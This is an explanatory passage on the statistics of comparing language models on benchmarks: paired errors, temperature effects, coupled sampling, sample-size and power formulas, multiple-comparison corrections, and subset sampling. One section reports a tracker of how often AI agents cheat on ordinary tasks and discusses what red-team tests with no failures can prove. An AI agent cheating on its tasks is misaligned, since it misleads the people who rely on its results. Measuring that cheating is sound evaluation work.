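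Repeated runs also make it easy to calculate the wrong error bar. With 99 problems and five runs, each model has 495 results, but they are not independent. Zhou and colleagues found that treating them as independent typically gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for the existing ones. For new problems, testers should average each problem's runs and calculate the standard error from those averages. When Zhou and colleagues used suitable paired intervals, they could not distinguish the two models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking.

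With enough runs, any gap between two models on a fixed list of tasks can be detected. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a two-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs, and a one-point gain about 36. These numbers are consistent with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs and an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed. But even 36 runs would not show that the gain carries over to other programming tasks.

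Averaging also assumes that single-attempt accuracy is what matters. Wang gives an example in which model A has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and model B has a 90% chance. B's average is much higher, but if users take the most common of many answers, both models will be right almost every time. In another example, A has a 10% chance on every question, while B always solves half of them and never solves the rest. B averages 50% on single attempts and A averages 10%. But if a program can check the answers and the models can keep trying, A will eventually solve every question, while B will still solve only half.

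These measures can differ widely for real agents. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' setups, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times. The 52.9% figure would matter most to someone who can test attempts and discard the failures, and the 15.5% figure to someone who needs the agent to work every time.

### Why lowering the temperature is a poor remedy

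At a temperature of 0, a model always picks the most likely token, which should make its answers repeatable. Miller advises against using this setting to reduce noise, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. One reason is that it can turn answer noise into question noise, and repeated runs reduce only answer noise.

If a model's chances of answering correctly on a true-or-false test are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then at temperature 0 it always gets a question right if its chance was above 50% and always wrong if it was below. This removes the answer noise but triples the question noise from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is 1/4 at either temperature, but more runs at the original temperature could have reduced it toward 1/12.

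Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. If a model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, it averages 67% at the original temperature. Three quarters of those chances are above 50%, so it scores 75% at temperature 0. The variance for a single run falls slightly, from 0.22 to 0.19, but the score no longer estimates how well the model does at its original temperature.

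Measurements support both concerns. On CRUXEval, Wang found about the same total noise in the gap between models' scores at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it was question noise at 0.2 and answer noise at 0.8. In Bjarnason and colleagues' simpler harness, DeepSWE-preview's average fell from 31.4% at a temperature of 1 to 20.4% at 0. The larger model Devstral-2 did not change significantly, scoring 63.5% at its usual temperature of 0.2 and 63.8% at 0. Running both models at temperature 0 for a cleaner comparison would therefore have widened the gap between them by about 11 points.

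Temperature 0 didn't make the agents' results repeatable either. The scores didn't vary less from pass to pass in any of the six combinations of model and harness. They sometimes varied more, although ten passes are too few to measure such a change well.

Models' answers vary partly because of how companies run them. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because the computer rounds as it adds, a different order can give a slightly different result. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that companies' services are not fully repeatable even at temperature 0. *GYROval* (2026) recounts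 that the lab ran one prompt 1,000 times on a large open model and got 80 different answers. With software whose calculations do not depend on the batch, all 1,000 answers were the same.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) recommends that testers who have the resources use a temperature above 0 and several runs. Its experiments showed that results at temperature 0 can change significantly with the batch size and with the number and type of processors, so the result of a single run depends partly on the hardware.

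If a multiple-choice question needs only a one-token answer, testers can remove answer noise by using the probability the model gives to the correct token as its score. This is better than averaging repeated runs because it gives the average that unlimited runs would approach, without sampling any answers. It doesn't work when the model reasons before answering, because the probability of the final answer then depends on the reasoning the model wrote in that run.

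### Giving both models the same random numbers

When models have to generate answers, testers can try to expose both to the same chance variation. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) do this by using the same random numbers for both models.

At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software then draws a random number for each token from the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. Over many draws, this picks each token about as often as its probability predicts. Normally the software draws new random numbers for each model. In coupled generation, it uses the same numbers for both models at each position in their answers.

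Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and model A gives the right answer a probability of 60% while model B gives it 70%. Both models use the same random numbers, 0.1 for the right answer and 0.7 for the wrong one. Each model adds these to the natural logs of its probabilities and chooses the answer with the higher total. A's totals are −0.51 + 0.1 = −0.41 for the right answer and −0.92 + 0.7 = −0.22 for the wrong one, so A answers wrongly. B's totals are −0.26 and −0.50, so B answers correctly. Other draws may make both models right or both wrong, but no draw can make A right and B wrong.

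With separate random numbers, the models give different answers 46% of the time, and the difference between their scores has a variance of 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45. With shared numbers, they differ only 10% of the time, always in B's favour, and the variance falls to 0.09. A tester therefore needs a fifth as many runs of this question to measure the difference with the same precision. The average gap is still ten points, because sharing the numbers does not change how often each model is right.

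Savings in practice are smaller. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared versions of Llama with one billion and three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on MMLU's college computer science questions. With coupling, they needed 40% fewer samples to estimate the gap between the two models to within about 3.4 points. For very similar models, the saving reached 75%.

On MMLU, the models answered with a single letter, so testers with access to the probabilities could have calculated the expected scores directly. Longer answers are a harder test for coupling because that shortcut is unavailable. On HumanEval and the school mathematics test GSM8K, coupling helped with closely related models, such as an eight-billion-parameter Llama and a compressed copy of it. For other pairs, the scores were not positively correlated, so coupling did not help. This is probably because the shared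 random numbers apply to different sentences once two answers diverge.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues also found that coupling can change a ranking based on win rates, or how often a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. In their example, three models answer two prompts, and each prompt has a better and a worse answer. Each model's win rate is an average over both prompts and its two opponents.

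| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the better answer, first prompt | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| Chance of the better answer, second prompt | 100% | 90% | 89% |
| Win rate with separate random numbers | 15.45% | 15.68% | 16.23% |
| Win rate with shared random numbers | 5.25% | 2.25% | 3.00% |

The top-ranked model changes from Model 3 to Model 1 when the models share random numbers instead of using separate ones. This change depends on ignoring ties. For any pair of models in this example, wins minus losses are the same under both methods, so if each tie counted as half a win, both would rank Model 1 first, Model 3 second and Model 2 third. When answers can have more than two levels of quality, the two methods may still disagree even if ties are counted this way.

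In an experiment with 500 real prompts and GPT-4o as the judge, the eight-billion-parameter Llama and its compressed copy had win rates of 38.6% and 38.3% when they used separate random numbers, too close to rank. When they shared random numbers, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original ranked above the copy. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that some apparent advantages in ordinary comparisons come from the randomness of the answers. But people who use two models never get answers generated with shared random numbers, so separate numbers are better for predicting which model's answer a user will prefer. Shared numbers are more useful to a developer checking whether compression has made a model worse.

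Coupling requires the models to share a vocabulary of tokens, and models from different companies usually don't. Converting both to work letter by letter could get around this, but the conversion is approximate and might change which model does better. Testers also need access to the models' token probabilities or control over the random draws. The open-source program SGLang accepts a seed with each request, but its fully repeatable mode is about 34% slower on average, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). For models from different companies, repeated runs are usually the only practical way to reduce answer noise.

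## How many questions a comparison needs

Testers usually calculate the standard error of the gap between two models' scores after a test. If they estimate it beforehand, they can work out how many questions they need to detect a gap large enough to matter to them.

### False positives, power and the smallest detectable gap

A comparison can miss a real gap between two models, or it can produce a false positive, which is a significant gap between models that are in fact equally good. With the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, false positives occur in 5% of comparisons between equal models. Power is the probability that a test detects a true gap of a stated size. The size matters because a test that nearly always detects a ten-point gap may rarely detect a one-point gap. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true gap that the test detects with a chosen power, usually 80%.

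Suppose the true gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors. Chance is as likely to push the measured gap below the threshold as above it, so the power is only 50%. To reach 80%, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. Therefore

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.80 × standard error

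Miller puts the paired standard error into this equation and solves for the number of questions:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (Q + V_A/K_A + V_B/K_B) / δ²

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of independent questions, which both models answer |
| z₁ | Threshold for significance, 1.96 for a false-positive rate of 5% |
| z₂ | Allowance for power, 0.84 for 80% and 1.28 for 90% |
| Q | Question noise in the gap, as a variance |
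| V_A, V_B | Answer noise of each model, as a variance |
| K_A, K_B | Number of times each model answers each question |
| δ | The gap to detect, written as a fraction, so three points is 0.03 |

Because δ is squared, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many questions.

In Miller's first example, the scores contain no answer noise and Q is 1/9. Detecting a three-point gap then takes about 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. The 1/9 comes from the arithmetic slip described earlier, and the correct value, 1/12, gives about 727 questions. But the example assumes that testers can read each model's chance of success directly from its token probabilities. If each model instead writes one answer per question, with an answer noise of 1/6, the same gap takes about 3,600 questions, so a thousand can be too few for an ordinary comparison.

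The second example includes that answer noise and has 198 questions, the same number as GPQA-Diamond. Miller calculates that increasing the runs per question from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. With the corrected variance, the minimum falls from 12.9 points to 6.8. Even unlimited runs would leave it at 5.7 points, so a test of this size cannot reliably detect a three-point difference between two such models.

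### The 72% and 69% models again

In the earlier example, model A scored 72% and model B scored 69% on the same 1,000 questions, and we considered both a high and a low overlap between the questions they got right. The table treats this three-point gap as the true gap.

| Comparison | Questions needed for 80% power | Power with 1,000 questions | Minimum detectable effect with 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
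| Paired, high overlap | 780 | 89% | 2.6 points |
| Paired, low overlap | 2,350 | 45% | 4.6 points |
| Unpaired | 3,620 per model | 31% | 5.7 points |

The last row assumes that each model answers its own separate questions, so the testers would need 7,240 altogether.

Low power also makes significant results misleading. With low overlap and 1,000 questions, a measured gap must reach 3.2 points to be significant, which is more than the true gap of three. Every significant result in A's favour would therefore exaggerate its lead, showing an average of about 4.4 points. If testers publish only significant results, readers will see only these inflated gaps.

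### Planning before the results exist

The formula needs variances that testers don't know until they have run the models. Miller suggests estimating them from earlier results. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, offer a simpler method for right-or-wrong scores, based on the share of questions on which the models disagree. The variance of the difference can't exceed that share, so

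minimum detectable effect ≤ 2.80 × √(share of discordant questions / n)

If two models disagree on 10% of the questions, the smallest difference in accuracy that the comparison can reliably detect is 8.9 points with 100 questions and 4.0 points with 500. If they disagree on 5%, it is 2.8 points with 500 questions.

Zhuang and colleagues compared four models with compressed copies of themselves on 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. The largest of the 16 changes in score was 3.2 points, which is below the minimum detectable effect at 10% disagreement but above it at 5%. They had not kept the results for individual questions, so they couldn't determine the actual disagreement rate.

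Testers also have to decide how small a gap they need to detect. In *Music I Care About*, Sourada, Vendrame and Hajič (2026) present software that makes a music test from a user's own scores and recordings. They argue that someone choosing a model for practical work also considers price and speed, and so doesn't need to detect tiny gaps. They estimated that 75 questions are enough to detect a gap of 12 points, 300 for six points and 1,500 for two.

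Those estimates are too optimistic for a single test. Sourada and colleagues based each one on ten random tests of the stated size, so the estimate for 300 questions used about 3,000. For two models that each score about 45%, with a correlation of 0.5, a single test of 300 independent questions has a minimum detectable effect of about eight points. Their questions also weren't independent, because each one appeared in three forms (audio, sheet music and text notation) and all were about the same ten chorales. In their comparison of eight models, Gemini 3.1 Pro led by 12.7 points and the other seven were all within seven points of one another, so the test supports naming Gemini the best much better than it supports ranking the others.

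### How many leaderboard gaps are large enough

Kotawala used the same sample-size formula, with one run per question, to check published leaderboards. For each pair of models, Kotawala calculated how many questions would give 80% power to detect a gap as large as the one observed, and called the pair "unresolved" if the test had fewer. Of the 40 comparisons among five small models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 were unresolved.

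| Size of the gap | Comparisons | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| More than 5 points | 23 | 0 |

To check the formula, Kotawala took three of the larger gaps, calculated the number of questions each needed, and drew 1,000 random samples of that size from the real results. McNemar's test detected the gap in 80% to 83% of samples, close to the intended 80%.

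On MMLU-Pro, Kotawala compared adjacent models in the top ten. Four of the nine pairs were unresolved, even with 12,032 questions. The number of questions needed depended on the correlation between the two models' scores as well as the gap between them. The top two models differed by 1.18 points, but comparing them required only about 1,700 questions because their scores had a correlation of 0.92. Comparing the fifth and sixth required 5,786 questions, despite a larger gap of 1.88 points, because their correlation was 0.45.

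After Kotawala grouped the questions by subject, six of the nine pairs were unresolved. Grouping multiplies the number of questions needed by approximately

1 + (average group size − 1) × correlation of the score differences within a group

MMLU-Pro has about 859 questions per subject, so even a tiny correlation within subjects greatly increases the number of questions needed. For the fourth and fifth models, a correlation of only 0.036 raised that number from 432 to 13,621, even though their scores differed by 6.6 points. The formula assumes that the extra questions come in new groups of the same size. More questions from the same 14 subjects would show little about how the models compare on other subjects.

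A gap can be significant without being resolved, because significance requires 1.96 standard errors and resolution requires 2.80. The grouped lead of the fourth model over the fifth is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is significant but unresolved. The borderline HellaSwag comparison described earlier had about half the questions needed to resolve its gap. If the true gap equals the observed 0.46 points, there is only about an even chance that a new test of the same length produces a significant result.

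Kotawala acknowledges that, for a single pair of models, the ratio of actual to required questions adds no information beyond the p-value. When the observed gap is close to zero, it is also a poor guide to the true gap. The calculation is therefore most useful before a test, with a gap the tester chooses. After the test, the confidence interval is easier to interpret.

Kotawala also warns about a mistake that roughly halves the calculated number of questions. Suppose two models score 65% and 60%, and their scores have a correlation of 0.30. Testing the models on separate sets of questions would take about 1,470 questions per model. A paired comparison needs 1 − 0.30 times as many, or about 1,030. But some formulas and calculators give 736 as the starting number because they include the variance of only one model's score. Multiplying that by 0.70 gives 515, about half the correct number. Kotawala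 reports that three of five common tools lead to this mistake when users adjust their output for pairing. Testers can avoid it by putting the variance of the paired difference directly into the formula.

### Many comparisons at once

A false-positive rate of 5% applies to one comparison. Four models make six pairs and six models make 15, so a table of results has many chances to show a gap that isn't real. If six comparisons were independent and all the models were equal, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and found at least one false positive in 19% of tests. The rate was below 26% because the comparisons share models, so their false positives tend to occur together.

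The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. It lowered the simulated rate from 19% to 4%. The Holm correction is less strict but gives the same guarantee. For 15 comparisons, it tests the smallest p-value against 5%/15, the next against 5%/14, and so on, and stops at the first one that fails.

Mandujano Reyes applied both corrections to six models of about seven billion parameters each, which had answered the same 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Their scores ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did after either correction. One of those three narrowly missed the corrected limit of 0.33% in a mixed model that accounted for both subjects and individual questions, with a p-value of 0.34%. That lead is best treated as borderline, whichever method is used.

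Mandujano Reyes recommends starting with a single test of whether the models differ at all. A repeated-measures analysis of variance does this by comparing the differences between the models' averages with the variation left after removing each question's difficulty. For the six models, the p-value was 0.05%, compared with 1.3% when the analysis ignored which scores belonged to the same question. This is strong evidence that the six models are not all equal, but the pairwise tests are still needed to show which ones differ.

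Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of questions needed. For 15 comparisons, the corrected threshold is about 2.94 standard errors, and keeping 80% power takes about 1.8 times as many questions as an uncorrected comparison. Kotawala calculates that for 40 comparisons the factor is 2.11. With this correction, the number of unresolved pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard rises from 11 to 14.

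The number of comparisons to count depends on the claim. A company that decided beforehand to compare its current model with one possible replacement has made one comparison, even if the same table lists 20 other models. Someone who searches the table for the largest gap has in effect made every comparison in it. Testers should decide which comparisons to count before they see the p-values, or they could describe a lucky result as the one comparison they had planned.

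For large tables, some researchers prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the gaps they report as real. It is less strict than Bonferroni and suits a reader who can tolerate a few wrong claims in a long list. It offers less protection to someone who will act on a single claim from that list.

### Why a growing leaderboard needs stricter thresholds

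Checking for significance repeatedly also raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose two equal models answer questions in batches of 100, and a tester checks after each batch and stops at the first significant gap. With ten batches, the chance of a false positive is about 19%. The chance keeps rising with more batches, and a tester who keeps adding them will eventually find a significant gap.

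An anytime-valid test keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5% however often the tester checks the results. Kotawala's version works like a running bet that the models differ. The stake starts at 1, and each discordant question multiplies it by a factor that depends on which model was right. If the models are equally good, the factors average 1, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The tester can therefore declare a difference as soon as the stake reaches 20.

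Kotawala simulated this for two models with a true gap of 2.4 points. The stake usually reached 20 after 1,000 to 5,000 questions, while a test with a single planned check would have needed 2,362. On MMLU-Pro, the stricter threshold required about 2.15 times as many questions and left five of the nine neighbouring pairs unresolved. The pair it added to the unresolved ones was the fifth and sixth models, whose ordinary p-value was only 0.006%.

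That verdict is stricter than MMLU-Pro needs, because its questions are fixed and nobody is adding more until a gap appears. On most leaderboards, the number of models grows instead. Each new entry on a board of 20 models creates up to 20 new comparisons, but an ordinary Bonferroni correction requires the total number of comparisons in advance. The organisers can instead divide the 5% among comparisons as they arise, for example by giving the first a limit of 5%/(1 × 2), the second 5%/(2 × 3), the third 5%/(3 × 4), and so on. These limits never add up to more than 5%, however many comparisons there are. A leaderboard that keeps adding both models and questions needs to correct for both.

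### Very small tests

The intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that these intervals work for benchmarks with thousands of questions but are usually far too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred.

If a model gets ten out of ten questions right, the variance of its scores is zero, so the usual 95% interval runs from 100% to 100%. Ten questions are too few to justify that certainty. The exact interval, which includes every success rate reasonably compatible with ten successes out of ten, runs from 69% to 100%.

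The usual 95% interval can be misleading when a test is small. Suppose a model's true success rate is 95% and the test has 20 questions. The model gets all 20 right 36% of the time, and the interval then shrinks to a single point at 100%, which misses the true rate. Over repeated tests, the interval contains the true rate only about 64% of the time.

The same problem affects gaps. Suppose A and B answer 20 questions and agree on 16, and A alone gets the other four right. The paired formula gives a gap of 20 points with a standard error of about nine, which looks significant. But if the models were equally good, the chance that all four questions on which they differ would favour the same model is 2 × ½⁴, or 12.5%, so the difference is not significant under the exact McNemar test. To reach the 5% level on that test, the models must differ on at least six questions, even if all of them favour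 one model. On a 20-question test, this means a gap of at least 30 points.

The number of discordant questions can therefore matter more than the length of the test. A model and its compressed copy might differ on only five of 500 questions. The exact test could not then give a significant result, although 500 questions would be enough for a rough interval around either model's average.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods as well as other standard ones, and provide a small Python library for the Bayesian calculations. A Bayesian method starts with a probability distribution, called the prior, for the unknown quantities and updates it with the results. In a comparison of models A and B, these quantities can be the true shares of questions that both get right, only A gets right, only B gets right, and neither gets right.

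If every combination of shares is equally likely at the start, the 20-question result leaves a probability of about 3% that B is the better model. The middle 95% of the updated distribution for the gap just includes zero. This is more informative than "not significant", but it depends on the prior. Someone who already believed the models were nearly equal would end with more doubt about A's lead. With so few questions, testers should say which prior they used and repeat the calculation with another.

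| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| One model's average on a small test | Exact or Bayesian interval |
| Right-or-wrong scores with few discordant questions | Exact McNemar test or Bayesian comparison |
| Graded scores on a small test | Paired permutation test, with a check for single questions that dominate the result |

### Rare failures and few scenarios

Safety tests often measure behaviour that a good model rarely shows. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages each model's rate over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%.

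In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios come from 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

As with Terminal-Bench, more runs would not reduce the question noise. An agent that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the rest would have a cheating rate of 4% even after a million runs. If the scenarios are a random sample of a wider population, the exact 95% interval for the share of that population in which this agent cheats runs from 0.1% to 20%. If another agent cheated 4% of the time in every scenario, 100 runs in each would give an interval of about 3.2% to 4.8%. The two agents have the same average, but the first has a specific fault that developers could look for, and we know much less about how common similar faults are.

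A single scenario can contribute up to four points, so one scenario could account for the gaps near the top of the tracker. Astra leads Opus 5.5 by 3.3 points. The gap between Astra and Sol is only 0.3 points, which could come from a difference of 7.5 percentage points in one scenario. Neither ranking is secure without a scenario-by-scenario comparison.

The large gaps are much more reliable. Faisal reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, 62 points more than Astra. Since each scenario can contribute at most four points to that gap, Flash must have cheated more than Astra in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios. The tracker is good evidence that the two agents differ widely in this kind of test, even though it has only 25 scenarios from 11 environments. New scenarios in new environments would do more than extra runs to separate the leading models.

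When a model has no failures in a test, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, so it is better to calculate the chance of seeing no failures. A model that fails on 1% of prompts will pass 299 independent prompts in a row about 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). Seeing no failures on 299 prompts is therefore reasonable evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. More generally, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n prompts with no failures is about 3/n, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts.

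Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines how well a test with no failures distinguishes a safer model from a riskier one. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass all of them about 59% of the time, and a model with half that rate would do so 77% of the time. A perfect score is only slightly more likely from the safer model, so it is weak evidence of which model is safer. If the failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, passing 458 prompts without a failure shifts the odds towards the safer model by a factor of ten.

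Comparing two models is harder still if both sometimes fail. Suppose one fails on 1% of prompts and the other on 0.5%, and their failures are unrelated. By Miller's formula, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 4,700 shared prompts. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it takes about 47,000. A claim that one model "fails half as often" after a few hundred prompts would probably be based on one or two chance failures.

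Kaur suggests looking for tests that separate safe and unsafe models more sharply. In a hypothetical example, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so one failed attack shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine. If unsafe models failed on 0.1% of prompts and safe ones on 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to shift the odds as far. An attack that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence of safety, however powerful it is. In practice, these rates are hard to know because testers rarely have a set of models already known to be safe or unsafe.

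The calculations also assume that the trials are roughly independent. If 3,000 prompts are small variations on ten requests, a clean result on all of them may be weak evidence of how a model will handle an eleventh request.

### What a non-significant gap means

A non-significant gap doesn't show that two models are equal, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. In the low-overlap example above, a model with a true lead of three points would fail to show a significant lead more than half the time. Zhuang and colleagues stress, about their compressed models, that a measured gap below the minimum detectable effect doesn't prove two models are equal either.

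To show that two models are close enough for some purpose, testers can use an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the largest gap that would make no practical difference. They then test whether the true gap is above the lower margin and whether it is below the upper one, each at the 5% level. This is the same as checking whether the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely within the margins. (The interval is 90% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% on one side.)

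Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions, and a company considers gaps of up to two points unimportant.

| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Only A right | 26 | 136 |
| Only B right | 24 | 134 |
| A's lead | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 90% interval | −1.0 to +1.4 | −2.5 to +2.9 |
| Equivalent within two points? | Yes | Not established |

Neither gap is significant, but only the first comparison supports treating the models as equivalent. In the second, A could be almost three points better than B, or two and a half points worse. If the models are truly equal, having an 80% chance of establishing equivalence requires about 1,070 questions in the first case and 5,780 in the second.

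A developer who has compressed a model usually needs only half of this test, because an improvement would be welcome. The developer has to show that the compressed copy is not worse than the original by more than the margin. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

A gap can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. If a very long test gives a lead of 0.5 points with a standard error of 0.1, the lead is almost certainly real, but it is unimportant if the smallest difference that matters is two points. That margin has to be based on how the model will be used, not on the results. A two-point difference may be trivial for a writing assistant but far too large if the score measures how often an agent deletes the wrong files.

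## Testing on only part of the questions

Agents that work through long tasks are expensive to test. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs of nine models across nine benchmarks for HAL, a public ranking of AI agents hosted at Princeton University.

HAL saves money by using *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a random sample of 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that one pass through those 50 tasks still had a median cost of $163 and a maximum of $1,600. At the median run's cost per task, running two models five times each on all 500 tasks would cost about $16,000.

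These prices are rough and probably too high. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) found that HAL's software had counted some model calls twice. This exactly doubled the listed cost in 70 of 134 runs, while 46 runs had the right cost. HAL confirmed the fault and added a warning in October 2026, but had not recalculated the costs by early November. Its prices also leave out the discounts companies give for stored input. Even half of $16,000 is a lot to spend on one comparison, so testers often run only some of the questions.

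### One random subset for both models

Testers who draw questions at random can give both models the same subset or draw a separate one for each. The table shows the minimum detectable effect for each choice, in percentage points, if the earlier pair of models, which scored 72% and 69% on 1,000 questions, are tested on only 200 questions each.

| | Gap on the wider population | Gap on the full 1,000 questions |
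|---|---|---|
| Same 200 questions, high overlap | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Same 200 questions, low overlap | 10.3 | 9.2 |
| Separate sets of 200 questions | 12.8 | 11.4 |

Testing both models on the same subset takes no extra work and always helps here. To match the precision of 200 shared questions, separate sets would need about 310 questions per model when overlap is low and about 930 when it is high. But none of these subsets would be enough to reliably detect the three-point gap between the two models.

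The right-hand column is lower because it has an easier target. If we only want to know what the full test would have shown, the error comes entirely from the questions we left out, and it disappears when we leave out none. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, use the standard correction for this, which multiplies the ordinary standard error by

√[(N − k) / (N − 1)]

Here N is the number of questions in the full test and k is the number in the subset. With N = 1,000, the factor is 0.89 for k = 200 and 0.32 for k = 900. The factor does not apply to conclusions about the wider population of questions, because the full test is itself a sample of that population.

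The correction also assumes that each model has one fixed score on each question, as in a file of recorded results. If the goal is to estimate the models' long-run average on the full list, the correction applies only to the noise from sampling questions, not to the noise from variation in the models' answers.

SWE-bench Verified Mini is a shared subset, so comparisons on it are paired, but it has only 50 tasks. If two models each solve about half of the tasks and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, a comparison on this subset can reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points or more. The top two entries on HAL's list scored 72% and 68%, a difference of two tasks. Two runs of the same Claude Opus 4.1 agent scored 54% and 68%.

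Stratified sampling can make the gap measured on a random subset more precise. Testers divide the questions into groups, such as subjects, and draw a fixed number at random from each. The model in the earlier example leads by 20 points on algebra and trails by 30 on writing. If the full test is half algebra and half writing, a random subset of 100 questions typically has about five too many or too few algebra questions, which moves the gap by about 2.5 points. Drawing exactly 50 questions from each subject removes that variation.

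Stratifying helps a comparison only if the gap between the models differs between groups. If one model leads by the same amount in every subject, stratifying by subject makes each model's score more precise but not the estimate of the gap, because pairing already cancels the shared difficulty.

Some testers take the same number of questions from every group. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) includes this method in its experiments. To reproduce the full test's result when the groups differ in size, testers have to weight each group's average by its share of the full test. Otherwise a group with 100 questions in the full test counts as much as one with 1,000.

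### How to spend a fixed number of runs

A tester who can afford 1,000 runs per model could use 1,000 questions once each or 100 questions ten times each. Miller's sample-size formula shows which is better. With n questions and K runs of each, the variance of the gap is

[Q + (V_A + V_B)/K] / n = (K × Q + V_A + V_B) / (n × K)

The budget fixes n × K, so the denominator on the right doesn't change. The numerator grows with K because every repeat replaces a new question, so one run per question is best as long as unused questions remain. The table uses the earlier example, where Q is 1/12 and each model's answer noise is 1/6.

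| Questions | Runs per question | Standard error of the gap | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.0 points | 5.7 points |
| 500 | 2 | 2.2 points | 6.3 points |
| 200 | 5 | 2.7 points | 7.7 points |
| 100 | 10 | 3.4 points | 9.6 points |

Repeating questions becomes worthwhile when there are no new ones left to run, as in the earlier example with only 198 questions. Running new questions before repeating any is also better when the goal is to measure performance on the full list itself, because answer noise then depends only on the total number of runs, while question noise falls to zero once every question has been run.

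This assumes that a new question costs no more than a repeat, which is true of a published test but not if someone has to write and check each question. In that case, the best number of runs per question is

K = √[(V_A + V_B)/Q × (cost of adding a question / cost of one more run of both models)]

In the example, the answer noise of the two models together is four times the question noise. If adding a question costs nine times as much as running both models once more, each model should answer each question √(4 × 9) = 6 times.

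The models can also differ in price, and Miller's formula allows a different number of runs for each. Error is lowest for a given cost when each model's number of runs is proportional to the square root of the ratio of its answer noise to its price per run. Suppose A costs $9 per run and B costs $1, with the same answer noise V. Four runs of each cost $40 per question and leave answer noise of V/4 + V/4 = 0.50V in the gap. Three runs of A and nine of B cost $36 and leave V/3 + V/9 = 0.44V.

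Running the cheaper model more times per question is fair when the score is the average over attempts, since more attempts make an average more precise without raising it. If the score is the best of several attempts, the extra runs give the cheaper model an unfair advantage because it has more chances to succeed.

### Choosing representative questions

A random subset may contain several questions that provide nearly the same information. Other methods try to avoid this by using earlier models' results. They group questions that the same models tended to get right, pick one question to represent each group, and weight the new model's score on that question by the group's size.

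The best-known example is from Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), who argued in *tinyBenchmarks* that 100 well-chosen questions are enough to estimate a model's score on the roughly 14,000 questions in MMLU. They reported an average error below two points. To choose the questions, they used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability along with properties of each question, such as its difficulty. Some versions of their approach also use item response theory to predict the model's results on the questions it has not answered.

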